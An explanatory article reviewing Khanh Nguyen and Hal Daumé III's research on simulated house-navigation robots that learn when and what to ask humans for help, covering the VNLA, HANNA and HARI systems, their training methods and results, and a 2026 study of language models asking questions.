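# Hal Daumé III and Khanh Nguyen on agents that learn when to ask humans for help

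## Who did the work, and the ideas it builds on

Khanh Nguyen and Hal Daumé III are computer scientists who have studied how an artificial agent can learn to ask people for help while it works. Most of this research dates from 2018 to 2022, when Nguyen was Daumé's doctoral student at the University of Maryland. Its core is three papers about simulated robots that search houses for objects. The robots often get lost, and they have to learn when asking for directions is worth someone's trouble and, in the last paper, what to ask for.

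Suppose someone tells such a robot to "find a mug" in a house it has never entered. The robot has a camera, but no map and no way to locate itself. At each step it can keep walking, possibly away from the kitchen, or ask someone for help. *Help, Anna!* (Nguyen and Daumé, 2019) gives a version of this example in which the robot starts in a bedroom, gets lost around a bathroom and asks for help. A simulated person replies with walking directions to a spot in the living room and a picture of the view from there. The robot reaches the spot, gets lost again, asks again, and finally finds the kitchen. Asking more often would make the robot more likely to succeed, but a robot that asks at every step saves its owner very little effort, and people may be absent or may tire of answering.

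In a talk at Maryland, *Empowering Navigation Agents with Natural Multimodal Assistance from Humans*, Nguyen (2019) compared the robot to a tourist who has left her phone and wallet at the hotel and finds her way back by asking locals. The tourist needs to notice that she is lost and to turn directions like "left at the church" into steps. Nguyen's robots have to learn both skills together, since a well-timed question doesn't help if the robot cannot follow the answer.

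### The people and the three papers

Daumé is a professor of computer science and language science at the University of Maryland. According to the university's *Hal Daumé III* profile, he directs its interdisciplinary AI institute and leads TRAILS, a federally funded institute on trustworthy AI. His field is natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. Nguyen also worked in that field before he studied how agents ask for help. In a 2015 paper, he and Brendan O'Connor examined whether the probabilities that language-processing models attach to their outputs can reveal when the models are wrong. In a 2017 paper, he, Daumé and Jordan Boyd-Graber trained a translation system on noisy ratings instead of reference translations.

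Nguyen wrote the first of the three papers on asking for help, *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (2018), with Debadeepta Dey, Chris Brockett and Bill Dolan of Microsoft Research. Daumé was not a co-author. The paper introduced a task called VNLA and was presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2019. Nguyen and Daumé then wrote *Help, Anna!*, which introduced the HANNA simulator and appeared at the language-processing conference EMNLP later that year. They wrote the last paper, *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information from Humans*, with Yonatan Bisk, and it appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2022. Nguyen writes on a personal website that its system, HARI, can decide "when and what question to ask".

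All three projects became part of Nguyen's doctoral dissertation, *Enriching Communication Between Humans and AI Agents* (2022), which Daumé supervised. In it, Nguyen argues that ordinary users bear much of the risk when an AI system fails, yet a small group of developers holds nearly all the power to train and change it. Nguyen's view is that an agent that can express a specific doubt and act on the advice it receives would give users some of that power and make serious mistakes less likely. Nguyen has described the general aim as building agents "that can be easily controlled by humans", and calls this a necessary first step towards AI that is both safe and useful.

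These are Nguyen's words, not Daumé's. *Help, Anna!*, which Daumé co-wrote, makes a more practical case: an agent that can use human help may complete tasks beyond its own ability, and one that chooses its requests carefully demands less human effort. The two cases overlap but set different standards, because a robot could find many more mugs with help and still fail to ask on the one occasion when a mistake would be dangerous.

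After the doctorate, Nguyen spent a year at Princeton with Karthik Narasimhan, then joined the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley, with its founder, Stuart Russell, as mentor. *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) continues the theme with a benchmark for agents that must learn when to hand control to a more capable expert. The paper, dated November 2025, lists Nguyen's affiliation as Berkeley and is the latest firm evidence of the post. CHAI's *Our People* page also lists Nguyen as a research fellow, but some of its other entries are years out of date.

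### Policies, teachers and assistants

A policy is the rule that turns an agent's observations into its next action. Here the rule is a neural network that outputs a probability for each available action. The robots in the 2019 papers have a navigation policy for choosing where to go and a help-request policy for deciding at each step whether to ask for help. Both policies use only the current view, the current task and whatever record the agent keeps of its own past. They don't have access to the full state of the house, which includes the positions of the mugs.

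The agent gets guidance from two sources, a teacher and an assistant. The teacher is a program with complete information about the house. It can compute the shortest path to the nearest mug from any position, so it can always supply the correct action, but it exists only during training. The assistant is a human, or a simulated human, who answers requests both during training and afterwards, when the robot is at work. (The CVPR paper uses the word "advisor".) The assistant gives the robot a subgoal, a shorter and easier task on the way to the main one.

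The assistant therefore cannot control the robot directly. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with a passenger in a self-driving car. Taking the steering wheel is a direct intervention, whereas calling out "stop" only adds information to the car's surroundings, which the car still has to interpret. Advice in words can fail in a way that direct control cannot, because the robot may understand an instruction differently from the person who gave it. The assistant's knowledge may also be limited. In VNLA, for simplicity, it knows the whole house, but the assistants in HANNA know only certain routes and may be unable to direct the robot all the way to the mug.

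### Why copying a perfect guide fails

There are two main ways to train a policy. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error to collect the most reward or the smallest penalty. The main advantage is that nobody has to know the right action in advance, but learning is slow when rewards are rare. A robot exploring a large house that is rewarded only when it stops beside a mug will learn almost nothing from many of its attempts.

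In imitation learning, the agent instead learns to copy the actions a teacher recommends in the situations it meets. This method suits simulated houses well because the simulator has the map and can work out the best action at most points. The 2019 papers rely on imitation learning, while HARI uses reinforcement learning to learn what to ask.

The simplest form of imitation is behaviour cloning. The teacher walks the shortest path to the mug many times, and the agent learns to reproduce each step. But a perfect teacher never gets lost, so its demonstrations don't show how to get back out of the wrong bedroom. The agent's first wrong turn puts it somewhere its training did not cover, where it is more likely to err again, and each error can take it further from anything familiar. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions an agent trained in and those it has to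 act in.

In an invented example, an agent follows a 20-step route and has a 5 per cent chance of erring at each step. It has a 64 per cent chance of making at least one mistake. On average, it will spend one step off the route if it always recovers by the next step, but nearly eight if it never recovers. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed more generally in 2010 that, in the worst case, the total error from behaviour cloning grows with the square of the length of the task.

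The remedy is to train the agent on its own mistakes. The agent walks, wrong turns included, and the teacher marks the correct action at every place the agent reaches. The agent then learns from those corrections and walks again. Formally, training minimises the average error over the situations that the agent's own policy produces, rather than those the teacher's policy produces. Nguyen and colleagues state the objective for VNLA in this form. They kept behaviour cloning for the stretches in which the robot carries out an assistant's instruction, and they acknowledged that this leaves a gap between training and use.

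Daumé had worked on this problem for years before the robots existed. In 2009 he published *Search-based Structured Prediction* with John Langford and Daniel Marcu, on tasks such as labelling every word in a sentence. A program that labels words from left to right uses its earlier labels as evidence for later ones, so one early error can spoil the rest, as a wrong turn can. Their method, SEARN, starts with a policy that follows the correct answers. In each round it runs the current policy, measures how much error each possible choice would lead to by the end of the sentence, trains a new classifier on those measurements, and mixes the classifier into the policy. The policy relies less on the correct answers each round, until it uses only what it has learned.

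A second difficulty arises even when the teacher comments on the right situations. The learner may be unlikely to reproduce the best action, perhaps because it depends on something hidden behind a wall. He He, Daumé and Jason Eisner addressed this in *Imitation Learning by Coaching* (2012). Their coach recommends actions that are reasonably good and close to what the learner already tends to do, then moves towards the best actions as training goes on. They tested the method on a problem that clearly resembles asking for help, in which a program must classify something but incurs a penalty for each piece of evidence it obtains, so it has to choose which pieces to obtain before deciding. In *Help, Anna!*, Nguyen and Daumé cite the coaching paper and object that the usual teacher in imitation learning ignores what the agent can do.

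That objection applies most strongly to the help-request policy. A teacher can find the correct turn from a map, but the correct moment to ask depends on whether this particular robot would have gone wrong without help, which a map doesn't show.

### What a question is worth

Decision theory has a standard rule for when to ask. The agent compares the best result it can expect if it acts now with the result it can expect if it hears the answer before acting. The difference is the value of the information, and the agent should ask if that value exceeds what it would lose by asking.

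Suppose the robot is in a hallway and believes there is a 60 per cent chance that the kitchen is to the left and a 40 per cent chance that it is to the right. The correct turn gets it to the mug in 10 steps, while the wrong turn takes 30 in all because the robot has to walk back. Without help it should go left, which takes 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18 steps on average. With a reliable answer it needs only 10, so asking saves an average of 8 steps. If interrupting someone is as bad as walking 5 extra steps, the robot should ask.

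If the robot is instead 90 per cent sure that it should go left, doing so without help takes 12 steps on average. Asking would save only 2 steps, so the robot should walk on. The quality of the answer also matters. In the 60–40 case, an assistant who is right four times in five brings the average down to 14 steps. That saves 4 steps, just too few to justify asking. When the robot is already 90 per cent sure, this assistant's answer doesn't help, because the best choice is to go left whichever way the assistant points. Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor reason to ask, since the answer must also be able to change what the robot does.

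Sudha Rao and Daumé applied this idea to language in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, presented at the language-processing conference ACL in 2018. They collected about 77,000 posts from the technical help forums of Stack Exchange in which a reader had asked for a missing detail and the author had then supplied it. For a new post, their system gathers candidate questions from similar posts and scores each one:

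value of question *q* for post *p* = sum over possible answers *a* of P(*a* given *p* and *q*) × U(*p* with *a* added)

Here P is the probability of an answer, and U measures how useful the post would be with that answer added. If someone cannot install a program on Ubuntu, the right question is probably "Which version do you have?" Asking for the make of the wifi card would produce an answer that doesn't help. Asking whether they have one exact version and processor might produce a very useful "yes", but the answer will nearly always be "no". On 500 posts that experts had judged, the system ranked questions better than comparable neural networks that did not use the formula.

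The formula doesn't include a penalty for asking because its task assumes that someone will ask a question. The robot, however, has to decide at every step whether to ask at all. The 2019 robots don't calculate the value of a question. Their help-request policies learn by imitation, and the value of a question is a standard for judging the requests they make. Reinforcement learning comes closer to the theory. If each request carries a penalty and the agent learns to minimize its total penalty, an ideally trained agent will ask only when the expected benefit is at least as large as the penalty for asking.

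### The houses

The robots navigate Matterport3D, a collection of 10,800 panoramic views taken inside 90 real buildings, most of them homes with several rooms and floors. Peter Anderson and colleagues turned it into a simulator in 2018 by linking the points where the camera stood into a graph, with neighbouring points less than five metres apart. The robot jumps from one point to the next and sees the view from there. Although the pictures are realistic, the robot never has to avoid furniture or people as it moves.

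For VNLA, Nguyen and colleagues used 61 of the buildings for training, 11 for development and 18 for the final tests. They tested the robot in seen environments (training houses with new starting points and tasks) and unseen environments (houses not used in training). A robot can do well in a seen house partly because it has learned where the kitchen is. In an unseen house it has to rely on general habits, such as looking for mugs in kitchens, and on what an assistant can tell it.

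## The 2019 systems: learning when to ask for directions

VNLA is the simpler of the two systems. A person asks the robot to find an object in a particular type of room, such as a towel in the kitchen, and the robot succeeds if it stops within two metres' walk of one. It can turn its camera in steps of 30 degrees, go forward or stop. It can also ask for help, and the assistant replies with the next four actions on the best route, worded from a template, such as "turn 60 degrees right, go forward, turn left".

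According to Microsoft's *HELP! Training assistive indoor agents to ask for assistance via imitation learning*, Nguyen led this work during a summer internship, with Dey, Brockett and Dolan as advisers. Daumé appears only in the acknowledgements, for advice and support.

### Learning to follow the assistant's words

VNLA's assistant intervenes indirectly, giving directions in words instead of directly replacing the robot's action with its own, so the robot has to learn which actions the words stand for. This complicates training, in which the teacher normally marks the correct action wherever the robot's own policy takes it. Suppose the assistant has said "turn left, go forward" and the robot turns right. The teacher now recommends the shortest path from the new position, which may contradict the assistant's words, so a robot that learned from the teacher here might learn to ignore the assistant.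 But if it learned to carry on with the directions instead, it would be following a route that no longer leads to the towel.

Nguyen and colleagues avoid the conflict by making the robot take the teacher's actions for the four steps after each request during training, so it never strays from the directions it has received. Its own policy then takes over again. The drawback is that the robot gets no practice at recovering from directions it has misread.

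Misreading templated directions hardly affected the robots' success. In unseen houses, robots that had to interpret the directions succeeded in 34.5% of tasks, compared with 34.6% for robots that received the same directions while the assistant also controlled their actions. Robots that the assistant controlled without giving directions did slightly worse, at 32.2%, so the words seem to have been useful as extra information. But templated directions are an easy test of understanding, because each phrase corresponds almost exactly to an action. The human-written directions in HANNA were much harder.

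### Five reasons to ask, and a limited number of requests

At each step, VNLA's navigation network produces tentative probabilities for the next action. The help-request network uses these probabilities, the current view and the number of requests left to decide whether to ask. If the robot asks, the navigation network runs again with the directions added to the task.

The help-request network learns from a teacher of its own, which recommends asking in any of these situations:

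- The robot is more than eight metres from the shortest path to the goal.
- The robot is "confused", meaning that its tentative probabilities are spread widely over the possible actions.
- The robot has stayed in the same place for nine steps.
- The robot has at least as many requests left as steps.
- The robot has reached a goal, but its most probable next action is to go forward.

The robot also has a budget. Without one, as Microsoft points out, it would learn to ask at every step, because asking raises its chance of success. The formula is

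B = T × τ / k

where B is the number of requests, T is the number of steps allowed for the task, τ is the share of those steps that the assistant's answers may cover, and k is the number of actions in each answer. The experiments used τ = 0.4 and k = 4. In a task of 25 steps, B is 25 × 0.4 / 4 = 2.5. Since the robot cannot make half a request, the program allows two or three with equal probability, which keeps the average at 2.5. If each answer covered only two actions, the robot would get five requests. The formula thus allows a fair comparison between assistants who give long answers and assistants who give short ones.

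A budget is cruder than a penalty for each question. It limits the total burden on the assistant, but the robot gains nothing by leaving a request unused. Under the fourth condition, the robot should make requests that would otherwise go unused, whether or not the answers are worth an interruption.

### What good timing added in VNLA

Nguyen and colleagues compared several ways of spending the same budget. The figures are success rates.

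| When the robot asks | Seen houses | Unseen houses |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| At the start | 40.3% | 20.0% |
| At random steps | 43.0% | 25.1% |
| When the learned policy says so | 52.1% | 34.5% |
| When the teacher's rule says so | 52.3% | 35.0% |

Any help made a large difference in unseen houses, and good timing added about nine percentage points over random timing. Among the policies that asked for help, asking at the start did worst, probably in part because the answers overlap. Three requests on consecutive steps cover six steps of the route, while three spaced further apart cover twelve. The learned policy also asked early, making more than half of its requests in the first fifth of the steps, but it could adapt its requests to the situation.

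The learned policy came within half a point of the teacher it imitated, but a further experiment makes it doubtful that the robot had learned to recognise when it was lost. Nguyen and colleagues tried a teacher that used only the second, third and fourth conditions, and success in unseen houses was 35.5%, about the same as with all five. A robot can check those three without training, since they depend only on its own probabilities, its recent movements and its remaining requests. The other two conditions require knowledge of the map or the goal, so the robot has to learn to guess when they hold. On their own, these two gave a success rate of 8.8% at best, barely more than never asking.

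The paper calls these two conditions "very difficult to learn" and suggests that this is because the robot has memorised the training houses by the end of training and rarely gets lost in them. This biases it against asking for help, even though it will often get lost in the houses it enters next. VNLA is good evidence that well-timed help works, but weaker evidence that the timing has to be learned, because a fixed rule did just as well.

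The success rates also depend on a generous definition of "forward". If the next point on the shortest path to the goal is within roughly 30 degrees of the centre of the robot's view, going forward takes the robot there, even when another point is closer to the centre. A robot facing approximately the right way therefore gets some guidance without asking. Nguyen and colleagues chose this definition so that the teacher's actions would never lead the robot off the shortest path. Every policy in the table benefits from it, so comparing them is still informative, but the robots would probably have succeeded less often without it.

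### HANNA: strangers who know part of the way

HANNA replaces the ever-present assistant with several simulated people scattered around the house. The robot can ask for help only when it is within two metres of one of them. Each person knows certain routes that start nearby, each with directions written by a human, such as "Walk straight to the carpet in the living room." The person replies with these directions and a picture of the place where the robot should leave the route. Nguyen and Daumé compare this to travelling by subway, where a passenger rides part of one line, gets off and perhaps walks to another.

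The task is also vaguer than in VNLA. The request is only to "find a mug", with no mention of a room.

Human-written directions are expensive to collect. Linking every pair of N locations directly would take about N² sets of directions, but Nguyen and Daumé prove that a number proportional to N log N is enough if the robot follows them perfectly. The proof arranges the locations as a tree. From each location, people write directions to the locations one, two, four, eight and so on steps closer to the root, and directions for the way back. To get from one branch to another, the robot travels up to the location where the branches meet and then down. A stretch of 13 steps takes three sets of directions, for 8, 4 and 1 steps. In a house with 125 locations, linking every pair both ways would take 15,500 sets, while this scheme needs at most about 1,740.

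The actual houses have far fewer routes. Nguyen and Daumé reused directions from an existing dataset, which gave them an average of 211 routes connecting 125 locations per house. Coverage is patchy, so the robot may need to ask several people in turn.

These strangers know more than real ones would, because the simulator uses the full map to pick the route, and the point on it, that brings the robot closest to a mug. When the robot leaves the route, it also gets a picture of the view from the nearest goal. In the dissertation, Nguyen calls the simulated humans in this line of work "rudimentary" and notes that they are perfectly cooperative and rational.

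### Judging whether the robot was lost

HANNA's help-request teacher recommends asking if the robot is "lost" or "uncertain and wrong", unless it has already asked at the same location.

The robot counts as uncertain and wrong only when the probabilities it assigns to actions are spread out beyond a fixed threshold and its most probable action differs from the navigation teacher's. A teacher with a map can check both conditions immediately.

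The robot counts as lost if it will get no closer to its current target during the rest of the episode. The usual kind of teacher, which comments at every step, would have to predict the robot's behaviour to judge this, because a robot walking away from its target may be about to turn round by itself.

Nguyen and Daumé solve this with what they call a retrospective teacher, which waits until the robot finishes the episode and then labels every step. Because the teacher knows how the robot moved later, it can tell when the robot was already failing to make progress.

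They also prove that this teacher gives the right advice about being lost. A robot that gets closer to the goal without help has no need to ask, and for one that does not, asking either helps or makes no difference. The proof considers only progress towards the goal, so it ignores the trouble a useless question causes the person who answers. The definition of "lost" is also lenient, because a robot that gets one metre closer and then wanders away permanently does not count as lost before that metre.

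### Discouraging the same mistake twice

A lost robot tends to go round in circles. It returns to the same bathroom, sees the same view and takes the same wrong door. Ordinary imitation learning raises the probability of the correct door but pays no special attention to the wrong door that the robot has already tried. Nguyen and Daumé therefore add a second term to the navigation loss, the quantity that training minimises:

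loss = −log P(correct action) + α × average of log P(earlier mistake)

The average covers every wrong action the robot has already taken at this location while following the same instruction. The first term falls as the correct action becomes more probable, and the second falls as the old mistakes become less probable. The weight α balances the two terms and is 1 in the final system. The network also stores its past states and subtracts a scaled version of any that came from nearly identical situations, so that a second visit to the bathroom does not look exactly like the first.

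In unseen houses, the extra term raised the success rate from 41.9% to 45.4% and reduced the share of steps on which the robot repeated a navigation mistake from 25.2% to 20.5%. It had a larger effect on asking, reducing the share of requests the robot made at places it had already visited during the same task from 39.9% to 10.8%.

### How well the HANNA robot did

Nguyen and Daumé published two sets of results. In the first, the program ran tasks in batches, and whenever one robot had to clear part of its memory, all the others in its batch did too, so a robot's success could depend on which other tasks were in its batch. They then repeated the tests one task at a time and recommend the new figures, which are slightly lower. This report uses them.

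| When the robot asks | Seen: success | Seen: requests per task | Unseen: success | Unseen: requests per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 17.2% | 0 | 8.1% | 0 |
| At random | 78.4% | 4.1 | 36.0% | 6.6 |
| Every five steps | 86.6% | 3.5 | 33.6% | 7.1 |
| Learned policy | 86.7% | 2.7 | 45.4% | 4.4 |
| Learned policy, directions followed perfectly | 90.2% | 2.4 | 79.0% | 3.0 |

In unseen houses, the learned policy succeeded more often than either simple schedule and made about a third fewer requests. The comparison is not quite even, because training collapsed at α = 1 for the robots with simple schedules, so they had to use 0.5. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the learned policy still reached 41.9% without the extra term.

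In seen houses the learned policy only tied with asking every five steps, though it asked less often. Nguyen and Daumé argue that the timing of requests matters little there because success depends mostly on what the robot remembers. In another of their tests, which supports this explanation, robots that received only pictures, without written directions, still succeeded in 84.3% of tasks in seen houses, presumably because a robot that recognises the place in a picture may remember how to get there. In unseen houses, robots with only pictures succeeded in 29.9% of tasks, and adding written directions raised that by more than 15 percentage points.

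The last row of the table shows that if the robot never misread the directions, its success rate in unseen houses would rise from 45.4% to 79.0%. That is a gain of almost 34 points, compared with about nine from choosing when to ask instead of asking at random. Understanding the directions was therefore a much bigger problem for this robot than deciding when to ask for them.

### Did the robot know why it was asking?

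HANNA also trains a classifier within the help-request network to predict which of the teacher's conditions hold at each step. The classifier is meant to make requests more accurate and easier to explain, since a person could see whether the robot was asking because it was lost or unsure of its next move.

In the validation houses, which Nguyen and Daumé kept apart from the final tests, the classifier raised success in seen houses from 69.5% to 86.1%. In unseen houses, it cut requests from 8.1 to 4.5 per task but hardly changed success (45.7% without it, 45.4% with it). Nguyen and Daumé trace this to a difficulty that also arose in VNLA. As the robot gets better at navigating the training houses, it needs help less often, so the help-request policy has less to learn from and may be less prepared to ask in new houses.

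When the classifier predicted a condition, it was usually right. In unseen houses, 76.9% of its "lost" predictions were correct, as were 86.6% of its "uncertain and wrong" predictions. But it caught fewer than half of the real cases of every condition. It did worst at recognising that the robot had already asked in the same place, although that should only require memory. These figures come from the first set of tests, and they measure the predicted conditions rather than the robot's requests. Even so, a robot that is usually right when it reports trouble can still be in trouble much of the time without reporting it, which matters to anyone who relies on its requests to supervise it.

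### The same problem with a 2026 model

The figures for VNLA and HANNA date from 2019, and current models navigate far better. In *Ask to Evolve*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 100 tasks in which a simulated robot follows a written route through a house. It completed 86% of them without asking questions and 100% when it could ask, with an average of 1.66 questions per task. A weaker model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, gained much more from asking. Its success rate rose from 55% to 98%, with an average of 3.21 questions per task.

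The task is easier than HANNA's because the robot starts with directions for the whole route and always knows its own position. A second copy of the same model, which can see the shortest path, simulates the guide. When Sheng and colleagues stopped each run at the robot's first question about whether it had arrived, GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 90%. Directions along the way therefore account for about four of the 14 points it gained, and the rest came from checking the destination and correcting the final approach.

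The robots in the 2019 systems, VNLA and HANNA, could only signal that they wanted help, so the assistant gave the same kind of answer whatever difficulty the robot had. GPT-6 Astra writes its own questions. In one case, it asked whether a wooden door was its destination or whether it should continue through an archway.

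## The 2022 framework: learning what to ask

In *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information*, Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé (2022) let the robot choose what to ask for, whereas the 2019 robots sent only a signal for help. A robot that cannot tell which room it is in can make a different request from one that cannot work out where to look for the mug. Their system, HARI (Human-Assisted Reinforced Interaction), has to pick a request whose answer will improve the robot's next decisions (the speaker problem) and then use that answer (the listener problem).

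### The case against copying human questions

Nguyen and colleagues object to training a robot to imitate the questions people ask, because people ask about what they themselves don't know. Someone standing in a living room can recognise the furniture at a glance, so they rarely need to ask what objects are nearby. A robot with poor vision might need that information to work out where it is, but it would seldom see the question in a collection of human dialogue. The methods that Nguyen and colleagues contrast with their own include Daumé's earlier work with Sudha Rao, which ranked questions that people had posted on help forums.

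HARI's robot learns by trial and error which answers improve its own performance, but it can only choose from a short list of requests that Nguyen and colleagues wrote by hand. These requests correspond to things people say to each other in dialogues about navigation, so human conversation still shaped what the robot can ask. They are also much vaguer than the questions a person would ask. In the dissertation, Nguyen proposes combining the two approaches by extracting general kinds of request from a collection of human questions, then letting the agent learn through interaction when each kind is useful.

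### Five choices and a stack of goals

At every step the robot makes one of five choices:

- **CUR** asks for a better description of the robot's current location.
- **GOAL** asks for a better description of the place it is trying to reach.
- **SUB** asks for a subgoal.
- **DO** takes the step that the robot's navigation network considers best.
- **DONE** declares that the robot has reached its current goal.

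The robot keeps its goals in a stack and always pursues the one on top. SUB puts a new goal on top, DONE removes the top goal, and GOAL replaces the description of the top goal with a better one. When the robot removes the main goal, the task ends.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to find a newly bought rice cooker, an object it has never heard of. Between the choices in the table, it moves by choosing DO.

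| Choice | What the robot learns | Stack afterwards, top first |
|---|---|---|
| GOAL | The cooker is in the kitchen, next to a sink | Cooker |
| CUR | The robot is in the living room, next to a couch | Cooker |
| SUB | It should first find the statue in the hallway | Statue, cooker |
| DONE | Nothing; it decides that it has reached the statue | Cooker |
| DONE | Nothing; it decides that it has reached the cooker | Empty |

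The assistant does not confirm that the robot has reached the statue. If the robot chooses DONE too early, it resumes looking for the cooker from the wrong place.

The assistant picks each subgoal from the shortest path to the current goal, roughly halfway along but never more than three steps ahead. If that point is only one step away, the assistant describes the step itself, much as in VNLA.

### A fixed navigator and a policy that decides what it needs

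HARI uses two policies. The execution policy picks the next step, given descriptions of where the robot is and where it should go. It learns by imitating a teacher that has access to the shortest path, and then stays fixed. The higher-level intention policy makes the five-way choice. Its inputs are the execution policy's internal state, the probabilities that policy assigns to each possible step, and the previous choice. It can therefore learn to recognise when the execution policy is likely to go wrong.

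The execution policy also determines what counts as a useful answer, which is how HARI deals with the listener problem. Every answer is a description in a format the execution policy can already read. A new description of the current location joins the robot's record of what it has seen, while a new description of the goal replaces the old one. Answers help by replacing a task the robot cannot do with one it has learned to do, as when "find the rice cooker" becomes "find the sink in the kitchen", but they don't make it a better navigator. This only works if the robot already knows how to act on some descriptions, so the execution policy has to be trained first.

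Unlike the 2019 help-request policies, the intention policy has no teacher and is trained by reinforcement learning. A second network, called the critic, predicts the total cost from the robot's current position to the end of the task. Training makes the robot's choice more likely in similar situations if the actual cost is lower than predicted, and less likely if it is higher.

### What a request costs

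In the main experiments, the total cost of a task is

cost = 0.01 × (requests + moves) + steps left to the goal when the robot stops

Removing a subgoal adds no cost. Suppose the robot starts eight steps from the cooker. If it stops immediately, the cost is 8. If it makes 11 moves and 5 requests and stops at the cooker, the cost is 0.16. If it stops two steps short after the same number of moves and requests, the cost is 2.16.

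Each additional request adds a penalty of 0.01. Ignoring the time limit of 30 choices per task, a request is worth making if it reduces the expected final distance by more than 0.01 steps. Even a 2% chance of finishing one step closer would justify it, so the penalty assumes an assistant who hardly minds being interrupted.

When Nguyen and colleagues raised the penalty for each request and move to 0.5, the robot learned to stop immediately and failed every task. At that rate, 11 moves and 5 requests add up to a penalty of 8, the same as for stopping eight steps from the goal. A robot that knew the way should still have walked there, for a penalty of 4, but this one was not reliable enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

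Lowering the penalty for moves and requests raised the success rate, especially in new houses, where the robot could use more subgoals. The two penalties were always equal, so these experiments don't show how the robot would behave in the more realistic case where only the penalty for requests rises.

To speed up learning, training also gives the robot credit at each step for getting closer to its current goal and a penalty for moving away. Over a whole task, these adjustments always add up to the starting distance, so they don't change which policy is best.

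### Training with good descriptions, working with poor ones

The experiments imitate a robot that learns in a simulator and then works in real houses, where it perceives less. They have three phases.

In the first, the execution policy trains in 36 houses with rich descriptions of its surroundings. A rich description names the room and lists up to 20 nearby objects, with the direction and distance of each.

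In the second, the descriptions mention only the 100 most common objects, out of about 1,000, and no longer name the room the robot is in. The robot can still get the rich descriptions by asking for them. The intention policy trains under these conditions in the original 36 houses and 18 others that are new to the execution policy.

Those 18 houses let HARI's intention policy train with a navigator in unfamiliar surroundings, which the 2019 robots' help-request policies could not do.

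The third phase is a test in three settings: a familiar house with a new starting room, a familiar house with a new type of object, and a new house. The paper's appendix lists 11 test houses separately from those used for training and validation, so neither policy had encountered them.

The robot succeeds only if it stops at the exact location the person had in mind, even if another mug in another kitchen would fit the request. This test is stricter than VNLA's two-metre rule, and success rates from the two systems are not directly comparable.

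### What the robot gained from asking

The figures below are success rates on the test tasks.

| Help available | New start | New object | New house |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 16.4% | 3.0% |
| Rich description of the goal | 67.2% | 56.6% | 9.7% |
| Rich description of every location on the way | 77.9% | 30.6% | 4.1% |
| Both kinds of description | 97.8% | 81.7% | 9.4% |
| Requests placed by rule and chance | 78.8% | 68.5% | 12.7% |
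| Learned policy | 85.8% | 78.2% | 19.8% |
| Learned policy, assistant ignores what was asked | 81.1% | 71.2% | 16.1% |
| Learned policy, subgoals carried out perfectly | 94.3% | 95.1% | 92.6% |

The learned policy roughly doubled the success rate for new starting rooms and raised it almost fivefold for new objects. In new houses, the rate rose from 3.0% to 19.8%, which the abstract describes as "up to a 7× improvement". The robot still failed four out of five tasks in new houses, where it most needed help.

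In familiar houses, descriptions alone were enough for most tasks. A robot that always received both kinds of description did better than the learned policy, but it made about 12 requests per task instead of 4.8. At 0.01 each, the extra requests would have added about 0.07 to the cost. For new starting rooms, that robot's success rate was 12 percentage points higher, which would probably have outweighed the added cost, since every failure leaves the robot at least one step from the goal. This comparison is rough because the request counts are averages over all three kinds of task, but it suggests that the learned policy asked too rarely in familiar houses, even by its own cost function.

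Descriptions helped little in new houses. A robot told that it is beside a couch and that the cooker is beside a sink may still be unable to tell which door leads to the kitchen. A subgoal supplies that information. The learned policy, which could ask for subgoals, succeeded about twice as often as the robot with both kinds of description.

The policy also learned a sensible pattern of requests without a teacher showing it one. On the validation tasks, it asked about the goal at most once, in the first step. It asked about its own location less often as the task went on, and requested most of its subgoals in the middle of the task, after trying to reach the main goal without them.

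### How much came from asking the right thing

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the policy had learned to make the right request at the right time by comparing it with a robot that asked about the goal first and then made its other requests at random. Both made the same average number of each kind of request. In new houses, the learned policy scored 7.1 points higher.

Better timing may not explain all of that lead. The rule seems to have had the same allowance for every kind of task, an average of 1.7 subgoals. The learned policy asked for about one subgoal per task when the object was new and about 3.5 times as many when the house was new. It could therefore have gained some of its lead by asking for more subgoals in new houses, which is also a useful skill but a different one from choosing the right moment within a task.

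The assistant that ignored the robot's requests is a more direct test of the idea behind HARI. It answered one of the three kinds of request, picked at random. A robot trained with it succeeded in 16.1% of tasks in new houses, compared with 19.8% for the robot whose assistant answered the actual request. It also made more requests, 6.9 per task on average. Choosing the kind of help therefore produced a modest gain of less than four points in new houses and seven points for new objects.

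Following the answers was a far bigger obstacle, as it had been in HANNA. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the execution policy with one that always reached its subgoals, success in new houses jumped to 92.6%. That robot asked for 6.3 subgoals per task and made only 7.3 moves, so the assistant was guiding it almost step by step. The result shows how much the robot would benefit from better navigation over short distances, but a person who had to give that much guidance might prefer to do the task themselves.

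### Subgoals of subgoals

In the main experiments, the stack holds two goals, so the robot has to finish or abandon one subgoal before it can ask for another. If the stack holds three, the robot can ask for help with a subgoal. If the statue is three steps away and still too hard to find, the assistant can name a place two steps away.

On the validation tasks, this raised success in new houses from 21.6% to 33.5%, compared with 12.5% without any subgoals. But the average number of subgoal requests across all tasks rose from 1.7 to 5.0, and many of them did not help. For new objects, requests rose from 1.0 to 4.5 per task while success stayed at about 78%. For new starting rooms, success fell from 86.9% to 83.2%, apparently because the robot asked for subgoals when a description of its location would have been more useful.

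Nguyen and colleagues trace the over-asking to the critic, which overestimated the cost in situations where the robot asked for subgoals. When the estimate is too high, an ordinary result looks better than expected, and training wrongly reinforces the request. They suspect that the critic could not represent the different combinations of goals on the stack. Reinforcement learning removed the need for hand-written rules about when to ask, but the quality of the robot's requests depended on how accurately it estimated their value.

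### From a menu to free questions

HARI's assistant is always present, knows the robot's location and the best route, and answers every request perfectly. The robot receives lists of features, such as the name, direction and distance of a sink, instead of images or sentences, as if another program had already interpreted them. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this doesn't necessarily make navigation easier, because images also show colours, shapes and possible paths that the lists leave out. But using these lists means that HARI, unlike HANNA, did not test whether a robot can understand human directions.

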